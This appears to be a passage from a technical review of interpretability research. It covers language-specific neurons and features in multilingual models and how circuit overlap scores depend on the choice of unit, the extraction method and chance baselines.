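For example, with three languages, a neuron active on 30% of tokens in each has shares of one third and a LAPE of log 3, or 1.10, the maximum. A neuron active on 60% of Spanish tokens and 3% of English and Chinese tokens has shares of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and a LAPE of 0.37. A neuron active on 0.6% of Spanish tokens and 0.03% of the others also has a LAPE of 0.37, because the shares don't depend on the overall rate. To exclude such rarely active neurons, Tang and colleagues set a minimum activation rate (0.515 in Meta's LLaMA-2 70B). They take the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE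 and assign each one to every language in which its rate exceeds the minimum.

The method identified about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B as language-specific. This count is little evidence of how much of the model is specific to a language, because the rule is set to select 1% of the neurons. Where the neurons are and what they do is more informative.

Most of the language-specific neurons are near the two ends of the model. The second layer has about 7,000 and each of the last four layers has more than 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. Tang and colleagues think that the early layers convert text in any language into a common representation and that the late layers convert the result into words of the output language.

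They also deactivated the neurons of one language at a time by setting their values to zero. This mainly raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) in that language. When GPT-4 rated answers to open questions on a scale from 1 to 10, LLaMA-2 70B's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 with the Chinese neurons deactivated, and to 4.18 with random neurons deactivated. The separation between languages isn't complete, since deactivating the French neurons lowered the score of Spanish answers from 3.51 to 2.29 as well as that of French answers from 4.19 to 2.50.

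A neuron can belong to several languages. The counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so the 23,000 neurons belong to 1.5 languages each on average. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, probably because the two writing systems share characters. English has only 836 neurons, while the other languages have about 5,000 to 6,000 each. Tang and colleagues suspect that the dominant training language needs fewer dedicated neurons. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also finds that English has the fewest across several models, while languages with less training text, such as Quechua, Swahili and Tamil, have very high proportions in some of those models.

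LAPE measures how often a neuron is active, not what it contributes to a task. A neuron that is equally active in every language may still have different effects in each, since most neurons are polysemantic. Ferrando and Costa-jussà cite 2022 work by Aaron Mueller, Yu Xia and Tal Linzen, who instead selected neurons by their effect on grammatical agreement in multilingual models and found significant overlap between languages. LAPE finds neurons that separate languages, while this method finds shared ones, because the two select neurons for different properties.

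### The same score on SAE features

Because neurons are polysemantic, a neuron's preference for one language may mix several preferences. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues therefore computed LAPE for the features of SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B. They found 540 language-specific features among about two million.

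It would be easy to set this beside the neuron result and conclude that language-specific parts are much rarer among features, but too much else changed at the same time:

| | Tang and colleagues | Andrylie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | neuron | SAE feature |
| Model | LLaMA-2 70B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Languages | 7 | 15 |
| Text per language | 100 million tokens | about 40,000 to 120,000 tokens |
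| Rule | lowest 1% by LAPE, then a minimum activation rate | active on over 10% of tokens and at least 98% of examples in one language, with no other language at half that rate |
| Selected | about 23,000 (1%) | 540 (0.03%) |
| Where most of them are | first and last layers | middle to late layers |

The selection rule alone could explain the difference in numbers. Andrylie and colleagues changed it because SAE features are active much less often than neurons, and they wanted features that appear throughout a language, not just on certain words. Their rule excludes any feature that two languages share, while Tang and colleagues keep neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese.

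Andrylie and colleagues also located the language-specific neurons of Llama 3.2 1B, and their distribution over the layers resembles that of the features. So the contrast in the last row of the table probably comes from differences in the model, the languages or the text, not from studying features instead of neurons.

They also sorted features by how many languages share them. Features shared by nine to fifteen languages are mostly in the early to middle layers, while those shared by two to eight are mostly in the middle to late layers, like the language-specific ones.

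Suppressing the language-specific features raised perplexity mainly in the target language, so the model does use them. It is less clear that each one represents a language. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe features from examples of text that activate them. It described one English feature as responding to structural elements of formal or factual writing, and another to conversational and narrative fragments. Both descriptions are about style, and the features count as English because they are rarely active in other languages.

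Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, made a cleaner comparison by applying LAPE to both neurons and SAE features in the same models, on the same translated sentences. They used Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They also wrote Hindi, Chinese and other languages in the Latin alphabet, which changes the script but keeps the words and grammar, and selected the language-associated neurons and features again.

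For both units, the sets for the original and romanised text overlapped little, with Jaccard indices usually below 0.3. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even dropping the accents from romanised Hindi produced largely different sets. The overlap stayed low in the larger models, which translated romanised text fairly well, so a failure to understand that text doesn't seem to explain the result.

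In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between original and romanised text rose to about 0.3 for neurons around layer 9, but stayed low in every layer for features. A researcher might therefore see partial sharing in the middle layers by studying only neurons, but not by studying only these features.

The neuron sets and feature sets also changed differently when Verma and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence. The neuron sets changed only moderately in all languages. The feature sets stayed stable for languages with a distinctive script, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, where the overlap was often above 0.7, but they changed more for several languages in the Latin alphabet. One explanation is that the SAE has features for typical word sequences, which shuffling breaks up, while a polysemantic neuron averages over many such patterns. The values above 0.7 also give a rough ceiling for the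 overlap, since they show that the method can find much the same set twice when the text changes but the script doesn't.

Verma and colleagues replaced the values of certain neurons in Llama 3.2 1B on English text with their averages on Hindi text. Replacing neurons specific to the original script raised perplexity to 1.5 times its normal value. Replacing neurons that were in both the original and the romanised sets hardly changed it (0.95 times). Verma and colleagues did not repeat this test on the SAE features.

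The low overlap applies only to the neurons and features that LAPE selects. One that is equally active in all languages has a high LAPE and is in neither set, so these results don't show how much Hindi in its own script and romanised Hindi share overall.

### Features active in several languages

Counting every active feature, not only those that activate more for one language, gives a different picture. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced an attribution graph for each prompt. The graphs have similar outlines. Features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, while features that track the prompt's language lead to the right word in that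 language.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features into the parts of the graph that they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features with little influence on the answer. The shared proportion is therefore 74% if a feature only has to be active on all three prompts, and 37% if it also has to survive pruning in all three graphs.

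The graphs were tested by replacing features. When the antonym features were suppressed and synonym features from an English prompt were added, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat from an English prompt made the model give the opposite of "hot". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. However, the synonym features needed six times their usual strength, well outside the model's normal range. The graphs also miss one of the main steps, in which the antonym features change where attention heads attend.

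To see how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and used Claude to translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they computed the Jaccard index between the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and the set active anywhere in its translation. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages, which is stricter than chance overlap because it also accounts for features that are active on almost any text.

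The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets (English and Chinese, French and Chinese). According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. But each model needs its own transcoder, so the comparison can't fully separate differences between the models from differences between the features their transcoders learned.

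The score also depends on the length of the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a follow-up, presented as preliminary, in which the overlap grew as the samples got longer. This could happen simply because more features activate by accident in longer texts. To check, the researchers compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, then only the last. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences when the paragraphs were translations, but less when they were unrelated. Accidental activations should affect first and last sentences equally, so the researchers think the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. Overlap scores from prompts of a few words therefore aren't comparable with scores from whole paragraphs.

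Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, asked whether the shared middle layers depend on English dominating the training data. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%, and trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. They scored each feature with the same entropy formula as LAPE, applied to the share of active text sequences in each language and rescaled from 0 to 1, so that a high score marks a multilingual feature. They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often, so they didn't need a cut-off for which features to count.

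In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, so the rise in the middle layers doesn't require English. Llama 3.2 1B also showed the pattern, but a 4-layer model trained on short children's stories had similar scores in all layers. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to emerge, but the small model was also trained on different text.

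The attribution graphs mostly agree with the averages, although the result depends on the word the model has to predict. Circuits for determiners such as "the" stayed largely language-specific. Tokenisation also matters, because the models' tokeniser often splits Arabic words into small pieces that the first few layers must reassemble before they can represent the meaning.

Jannik Brinkmann, Chris Wendler and colleagues (2025), cited by Harrasse and colleagues, found that models encode grammatical concepts in feature directions shared across languages. Andrylie and colleagues note that experiments of this kind typically intervene on one feature in a middle layer. The layer-wise results suggest that shared features are easiest to find in middle layers, so such experiments can establish that shared grammatical features exist but not what proportion of a model's features are shared.

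### Where the results agree and why they differ

The most widely supported pattern is that models share their middle layers across languages, while their early and late layers are language-specific. Tang and colleagues found this with neurons, and Lindsey and colleagues and Harrasse and colleagues found it with transcoder features. The three studies used different models and different scores. The pattern is less clear in small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the language-specific features are mostly in the middle to late layers, with few at the start, and the 4-layer model has no distinct middle.

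Attention heads fit this pattern less neatly. In Gaperon, the heads that set the output language are mostly in the later layers, where neurons and features tend to be language-specific, yet several languages share these heads. Both findings can be true because a late head can be used for both French and German but write a different direction for each, which then activates different neurons and features. In this case, the disagreement does come from the choice of unit.

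Some other disagreements come from differences in the task. English and Chinese share most of their important heads on IOI despite their different scripts, while a change of script alone replaces most of the neurons and features that LAPE selects for Hindi. Solving IOI requires finding a repeated name and copying the other one, whatever the script. LAPE selects whatever distinguishes one set of texts from another, and script is the most obvious difference. A fair test of the choice of unit would compare heads, neurons and features on the same IOI prompts.

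Model size also seems to matter, but its apparent effect differs across the three units. Lindsey and colleagues found more features shared between languages in the larger of two models. Tang and colleagues observed that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language. Gidi and colleagues found that the similarity of agreement heads between languages rose with size in some model families and changed little in others, although it tended to rise during the training of one BLOOM model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a larger model has room both for more features that work in every language and for more neurons that serve only one. Tang and colleagues also look only at the 1% of neurons with the strongest language preferences.

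## The same circuits scored by components and by edges

The language studies differ in their models, tasks and prompts as well as in their units, so it is hard to say how much of a disagreement comes from the unit. A few studies avoid this problem by scoring the same pair of circuits twice, once by components and once by edges. The component score is usually higher, in one case about fifteen times higher. Whether this means that the two circuits connect the same components differently depends on how large the circuits are and on how stable each unit is when only the sample of prompts changes.

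### Searching for a second circuit

Chen and colleagues set out to find pairs of circuits that perform the same task with as few shared edges as possible. Their method gives every edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that the edge stays in the circuit. Training adjusts these numbers until the circuit performs the task with every other edge set to zero, contains few edges, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. Once they have a first circuit $R$, they run the search again with an extra cost:

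$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and the sum is over the edges of the first circuit only. Keeping one of those edges now adds a larger penalty than keeping any other edge, so the search leaves it out unless the new circuit does noticeably worse without it.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the search produced the two circuits from the earlier example of chance overlap, which have a component Jaccard of 0.64 and an edge Jaccard of 0.041. Each circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. When either circuit is removed, the rest of the model does so on about 46% of prompts, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components.

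In that example, the overlap expected by chance is 0.54 for components and 0.019 for edges. Size alone therefore accounts for most of the component overlap, which weakens this reading.

The same holds for the other tasks. Most of them test grammatical agreement with sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In the last, the model supplies a variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The chance column shows the formula for chance overlap applied to the share of components in each circuit.

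| Task | Component Jaccard | Chance level for components | Edge Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.041 |
| BLiMP | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.051 |
| Pronoun gender (herself, himself) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.062 |
| Pronoun number (herself, themselves) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.053 |
| Determiner and noun (these eyes) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.058 |
| The same, irregular noun | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.062 |
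| The same, with an adjective | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.075 |
| The same, irregular noun and adjective | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.064 |
| Python documentation | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.110 |

The component overlap exceeds chance by only 0.04 to 0.18. The Python task has by far the highest component score, but its two circuits each contain almost 90% of the components, so they would almost inevitably share most of them. The plain determiner task has one of the lowest scores but exceeds chance by one of the largest margins.

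The penalised circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the eight other tasks contain between 1.2% and 3.1% of the model's edges on average. Random circuits of those sizes would have an edge Jaccard of 0.006 to 0.016, and the observed values are roughly four to ten times higher. After the correction, the circuits have a moderate excess of shared components and a small excess of shared edges. The claim about wiring may still be true, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.041 doesn't establish it.

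The search's design also creates part of the gap. It penalizes shared edges but not shared components, so it can reduce the penalty by rerouting between components it already uses. A search that penalized shared components might find pairs with a much lower component score.

A fairer baseline for the edge score is the overlap between circuits found without the penalty. Chen and colleagues ran the plain search twice, changing only the random starting point, and the two IOI circuits had an edge Jaccard of 0.185. So even with the same model, prompts and method, about four-fifths of the combined edges appeared in only one circuit. On the other tasks the values were 0.20 to 0.26. The penalised pair's 0.041 is low compared with the within-condition overlap of 0.185, but the difference is much less striking than when 0.041 is compared with 1.

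The overlap between runs also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared two training goals using a different search method, Edge Pruning. When the circuit only had to get the task's answer right, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an edge Jaccard of 0.064. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair scored 0.34. On the Python task the two values were 0.11 and 0.34. More circuits satisfy a looser goal, so some of the variety comes from how loose the goal was.

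Repeating the penalised search 20 times gives IOI circuits that vary less than random ones would. Together they use 7,382 edges, about half of the roughly 14,300 that 20 random circuits of the same average size would cover. All 20 share 11 edges, whereas random circuits would share none. From these 11, Chen and colleagues isolated a three-edge path that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the model picks the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

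When Chen and colleagues forbade all three edges of the path, their search failed to find a good IOI circuit. But when they searched separately for each of the two IOI prompt templates, which differ in the order of the names, they found small working circuits without any of the three edges. Whether IOI has a core that every circuit must share therefore depends on whether the two templates count as one condition or two.

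Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect alternative circuits. If each part adds its own effect to the answer, a circuit's behaviour is roughly the sum of its parts' effects. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the number of parts, and small differences in the sum don't change the answer, so with enough parts, two different circuits must give the same answers. Their proof counts each head and each MLP block as one part, which makes 156 parts in GPT-2 small.

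By a rough calculation, the proof guarantees two matching circuits for much larger sets of prompts when circuits are made of edges than when they are made of components. The calculation assumes one score per prompt and a tolerance equal to the largest effect of any single part. With 156 components, the guarantee holds only for sets of up to about 20 prompts. With the model's 32,491 ordinary edges and circuits of 1,200 edges, it would hold for up to about 660.

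### Reworded instructions and renamed labels

Feldhus and colleagues made milder changes to the prompt, and their method is not designed to make the circuits differ. They used three tasks, which involve rating the grammar of a sentence (CoLA), the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). One version of each prompt rewords the instruction. A second version also renames the labels that mark the parts of the input, such as changing "Sentence:" to "Input:". They extracted a circuit for each version and compared it with the circuit for the original prompt.

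The table gives the Jaccard indices for circuits of 100 edges. The within-condition column averages ten random splits of the prompts. Random sets of edges scored between 0.005 and 0.068.

| Model and task | Edges, within-condition | Edges, reworded | Edges, renamed labels | Components, reworded | Components, renamed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
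| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Rewording the instruction changes the edges about as much as drawing a different sample of prompts does. The edge overlap after rewording is below the within-condition overlap in four rows and above it in two. Renaming the labels changes the edges more. In Qwen2.5-7B it lowers both scores, and on the similarity task the edge score falls from 0.60 to 0.32 and the component score from 0.74 to 0.51. In Gemma-3-12B the two scores can move in opposite directions. On the inference task, renaming the labels lowers the edge score from 0.54 to 0.43 but raises the component score from 0.58 to 0.62.

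Averaged over the six rows, going from reworded instructions to renamed labels lowers the score by 0.20 on edges and 0.11 on components. This suggests that components are the more stable unit, but the advantage depends on the cut-off. With 200 edges per circuit, the average drop is 0.15 on edges and 0.17 on components.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the circuits use the same components even where their edges differ, because they find a component Jaccard above 0.45 in every case. Their own results include an exception, a score of 0.385 for Gemma-3-12B on grammar with renamed labels and 50 edges. The broader conclusion still holds, since random component sets in these two models score only about 0.1 even with 200 edges. These circuits are small enough that a component score of 0.5 or 0.6 is informative, which was not true of the GPT-2 circuits.

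The ceiling needs a similar check. Feldhus and colleagues put the within-condition edge overlap for these comparisons at 0.65 to 0.80, but the values at 100 edges include 0.62 for Qwen2.5-7B on inference and 0.35 for Gemma-3-12B on grammar. Renamed labels score 0.34 on the Gemma grammar task, which looks like a large change if the ceiling is 0.65 but no change if it is 0.35. Neither comparison is reliable, because the reworded prompts score 0.56 on the same task, well above the ceiling of 0.35. This can happen when the ceiling is estimated from halves of a small dataset.

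### Components that repeat when edges do not

Within-condition overlap varies widely between models. Across five models and five rating tasks, Feldhus and colleagues found edge Jaccard values from 0.22 to 0.78. The largest model, Gemma-3-27B, has some of the lowest. On the inference task, its circuits from two halves of the data have an edge Jaccard of 0.31, compared with 0.65 for the smaller Gemma-3-12B on the same number of prompts.

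Components repeat better than edges across the two halves. On the grammar task, the Jaccard is 0.65 for components and 0.34 for edges. On the similarity task, the values are 0.67 and 0.59.

Feldhus and colleagues explain the gap by redundancy, meaning several equivalent routes between the same components. But noise in the ranking of edges could produce much the same scores. An edge Jaccard of 0.34 means that about half of one circuit's edges reappear in the other, and a component Jaccard of 0.65 means that about four-fifths of its components do. A component drops out only if all its edges do. If each edge independently has a one-in-two chance of reappearing, a component with two edges in the circuit reappears with a probability of at least 0.75, and one with three edges with at least 0.875. The observed four-fifths lies between these values. Distinguishing redundancy from noise requires an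 experiment on what the circuits compute.

The method that scores the edges matters too. Feldhus and colleagues extracted the circuits again with a variant that replaces the ordinary gradient with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its parts. For pairs of different rating tasks in Gemma-3-12B, the first method gave edge Jaccard values of 0.16 to 0.42 and the second gave 0.52 to 0.57. The component scores changed less, from 0.61 to 0.62 for grammar and inference and from 0.62 to 0.65 for inference and similarity. The exception was grammar and RewardBench, a test of preferences between answers, where the component score rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

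Changing the extraction method can alter a circuit more than rewording the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods' circuits for the same task and prompts had an edge Jaccard of 0.37 to 0.45 across the three tasks in the table, with 200 edges per circuit. Rewording the instruction while keeping the method gave 0.67 to 0.75. Component overlap was also lower between methods (0.51 to 0.58) than between wordings (0.80 to 0.86). Overlap between circuits from two conditions therefore means little if each was extracted with a different method.

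### Edges that several prompts share

The studies discussed so far extract each circuit from many prompts at once. Wu and Barez (*Query Circuits*, 2026) instead look for the edges that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. In one test, they compared seven 500-edge IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. One came from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts, one from a randomly chosen prompt, and five from what they call paraphrases of that prompt. The seven circuits have 66 edges in common.

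For IOI, Wu and Barez used other randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset as paraphrases, on the grounds that every prompt in it is a word-swapped variant of the others. They take the 66 edges as evidence of a common mechanism that doesn't depend on how the prompt is phrased, but the test mostly varies names, places and objects. Their multiple-choice experiments use actual rewordings, written by GPT-4o, to find better circuits and not to measure overlap.

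Still, 66 shared edges are far more than chance would give, since seven random sets of 500 edges would have none in common. A much smaller pool of plausible edges would be unlikely to explain the number either. Wu and Barez found an average Jaccard index of about 0.3 in their comparisons of IOI circuits, which is what random draws of 500 edges from a pool of about 1,080 would give. Only about five edges would appear in all seven such draws. The circuits therefore seem to have a stable core, while their other edges vary from prompt to prompt.

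Part of the variation is noise. With 1,000 edges, a circuit extracted from one prompt recovers on average less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit extracted from the whole dataset recovers about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. A circuit from one prompt can also fail on that prompt when a circuit from a different prompt succeeds. In the comparison of seven circuits, 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the original prompt's. A researcher who compared two single-prompt circuits would count many such omissions as differences between the prompts.

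### Where components and edges agree

The choice of unit made less difference in a comparison of whole tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, asked whether models handle the form of language separately from its use. The question comes from neuroscience, where many researchers think the brain's language network is distinct from its regions for reasoning. Hanna et al. chose five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, and five functional tasks, such as IOI, naming a country's capital and keeping track of which box holds which object. They added a version of the capital task that asks for the country.

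The circuits come from five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each was extracted with EAP-IG and keeps the smallest number of edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, so the circuits differ in size. Subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of the edges on average, and a task about the colours of objects needed 3.00%. Two circuits of these sizes can't have a Jaccard index above 0.24.

Averaged over the models, the median edge Jaccard between two tasks was 0.11. The two capital tasks scored 0.43, and the pairs among IOI, the colour task and the box task averaged 0.27. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs, so there was little evidence in the edges of a separate network for formal language.

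Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with components and found the same groups. The capital tasks again had very similar circuits, the IOI, colour and box tasks resembled one another, and the other pairs overlapped little. The component circuits contain about a quarter of the components on average, and two random sets of that size have a Jaccard index of 0.14. Random circuits containing 1% to 3% of the edges score 0.005 to 0.015. Chance could therefore explain a low component score between two tasks, but not an edge score of 0.11.

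The third unit was the neuron, which here means one of the numbers in the vector that a head or MLP block adds to the residual stream, not a hidden value inside an MLP block. Overlap at this level was low between almost all tasks, though some of the same trends were visible. Overlap among the formal tasks was not high for any of the three units.

Components and edges agree on which pairs of tasks resemble each other most, but two units of analysis can rank pairs the same way even when their scores differ widely. A few pairs here are also much more alike than the rest, such as the two capital tasks, which test the same facts in opposite directions. With a reworded or translated prompt, the question is usually whether one pair is similar enough to count as the same, and a ranking doesn't answer that.

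Hanna and colleagues also found that nearly all the edges shared by every task connect MLP blocks, and that these edges run through the whole depth of the model. Every circuit contains every MLP block. Leaving out the shared edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median edge Jaccard fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Some of the 66 edges that Wu and Barez found in all their IOI circuits may likewise be shared across tasks and not specific to IOI.

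In pilot experiments, Hanna and colleagues compared the tasks with two measures that weight every edge by its importance score, and all pairs of circuits came out about equally similar. They attribute this to the scores, because EAP and EAP-IG rank edges better than they estimate the size of each edge's effect.

The results for edges, components and neurons agreed most clearly on a transfer test, in which Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for one task on the prompts of another and measured its faithfulness. With edges, median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks. When they grouped the tasks by these results, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster, whether the circuits were made of edges, components or their version of neurons. The separation was sharper with components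 and neurons than with edges. Circuit size has some influence, since the large circuits for the colour task and for naming a thing's category do comparatively well on other tasks. It can't be the whole explanation, because the circuit for the box task is also large and does poorly on most other tasks.

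## The same tasks scored by components, by neurons and by features

Components and edges come from the same graph, and neither shows what happens inside an MLP block. Li and Subramani therefore extracted circuits for the same tasks from components and from the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks, and on one model also from SAE features. Their component circuits changed little between prompts, but also overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks. Their neuron circuits differed both between tasks and between prompts for the same task.

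They used six tasks. Two involve calculation: adding two-digit numbers, and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Two involve finding something in the prompt: IOI, and a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object the prompt describes. The last two are the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science exam questions. The models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. Each task had 1,000 prompts for finding circuits and 200 others for measuring accuracy.

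### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani extract a separate circuit $C_i$ for each prompt $i$, consisting of the top $K$% of parts by attribution score. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every part that appears in at least $P$% of the prompt circuits. Their main results use $K = 10$ and $P = 50$.

A task's circuit is consistent if it covers most of each prompt's circuit. With $n$ prompts, the measure is

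$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them belong to the task's circuit, that prompt contributes 21/24, or 0.875. Chance overlap raises this score less than it raises the Jaccard index. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the parts, almost no part would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, so $S_P$ would be empty and the score would be 0 for both components and neurons.

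A task's circuit is specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that the model loses on task $A$ when the researchers set the circuit of task $B$ to zero. With six tasks, the specificity gap of task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 80 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, so the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does about as much damage, on average, as removing the task's own.

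They also measure necessity. Removing any large set of parts does some harm, so they compare removing the circuit with removing a random set from outside it that has the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity is the accuracy after the random removal minus the accuracy after removing the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

### Components against neurons

The table gives results for both units with the two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP computes its gradients with the layer-wise relevance propagation rules that Feldhus and colleagues also tried.

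| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Neuron reuse falls to effectively zero by a threshold of $P = 85$, while component reuse still averages 60.8%. Component reuse averages 38.5% even at $P = 100$, where a component has to appear in all 1,000 circuits. Both kinds of circuit were necessary under EAP-IG, with a mean of 0.56 for components and 0.49 for neurons, so a circuit can matter to a task without being consistent or specific. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros left the contrast in place, with gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

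The component results depend heavily on the MLP blocks. A prompt circuit in Gemma-2-2B has 24 components at this cut-off, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 such blocks, so any two sets of 24 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. In the two Gemma models, the circuits of any two tasks had an index between 0.62 and 1.00, and the highest value was for IOI and Boolean logic, which have little in common. The small number of MLP blocks also explains the high reuse across prompts. Removing nearly every MLP block should ruin almost any task, so a specificity gap close to zero is expected. The random control can't match such a circuit either, because only two MLP blocks remain outside it.

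The other three models are a better test, since heads make up 51% to 74% of their component circuits. Their specificity gaps under EAP-IG were only −0.6, 0.2 and 2.7 points, so the lack of specificity isn't limited to Gemma, although these circuits also include most of the models' MLP blocks. Under RelP, which selects more heads in Gemma, the gap rose to about 13 points in both Gemma models and stayed near zero in the other three.

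The component and neuron experiments also remove different amounts of the model. The neuron circuits of Gemma-2-2B contain 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1% of the total. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons per prompt instead of the top 10%, the neuron gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Conversely, with only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Part of the difference between the component and neuron results therefore comes from the amount removed.

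The neuron circuits for most pairs of tasks barely overlapped. The Jaccard index never exceeded 0.19 except between the two ARC sets, where it ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, as expected for question sets from the same benchmark. IOI was an exception to the specificity result, because removing its neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy on IOI at all.

Li and Subramani then tested whether the components found in only one task's circuit matter mainly for that task. For each pair of tasks, they removed the shared components and, separately, the components found in just one of the two circuits. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive components usually harmed the other tasks about as much as that task. But when they removed addition's exclusive components, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% of theirs. In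 both Llama models, the addition circuits contain practically all 28 MLP blocks, while most other tasks use fewer, so the addition-only set probably includes blocks that the other tasks can partly do without.

Component reuse can also fall during training. In OLMo-2-1B, which has publicly released training checkpoints, components found in at least 95% of prompt circuits covered 44% to 67% of each circuit during the first 32 billion tokens. For most of the rest of training, they covered 0% to 26%, depending on the task.

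### Two scoring methods on one task

Li and Subramani compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP produce for the same task in the same model. The component circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. The average was higher, at 0.56, between the component circuits that EAP-IG alone produced for two different tasks.

Each method seems to select certain parts of the model more often, whatever the task. EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks and earlier layers, and RelP selects more later layers. If so, a high overlap between an English and a Spanish circuit would partly reflect the method used to find both. Similarly, Feldhus and colleagues found that changing the method altered their circuits more than changing the wording did.

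For neurons the order is reversed. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap index of 0.16, which is low but higher than the overlap between most pairs of tasks. Neuron circuits thus reflect the task more than the method, unlike component circuits.

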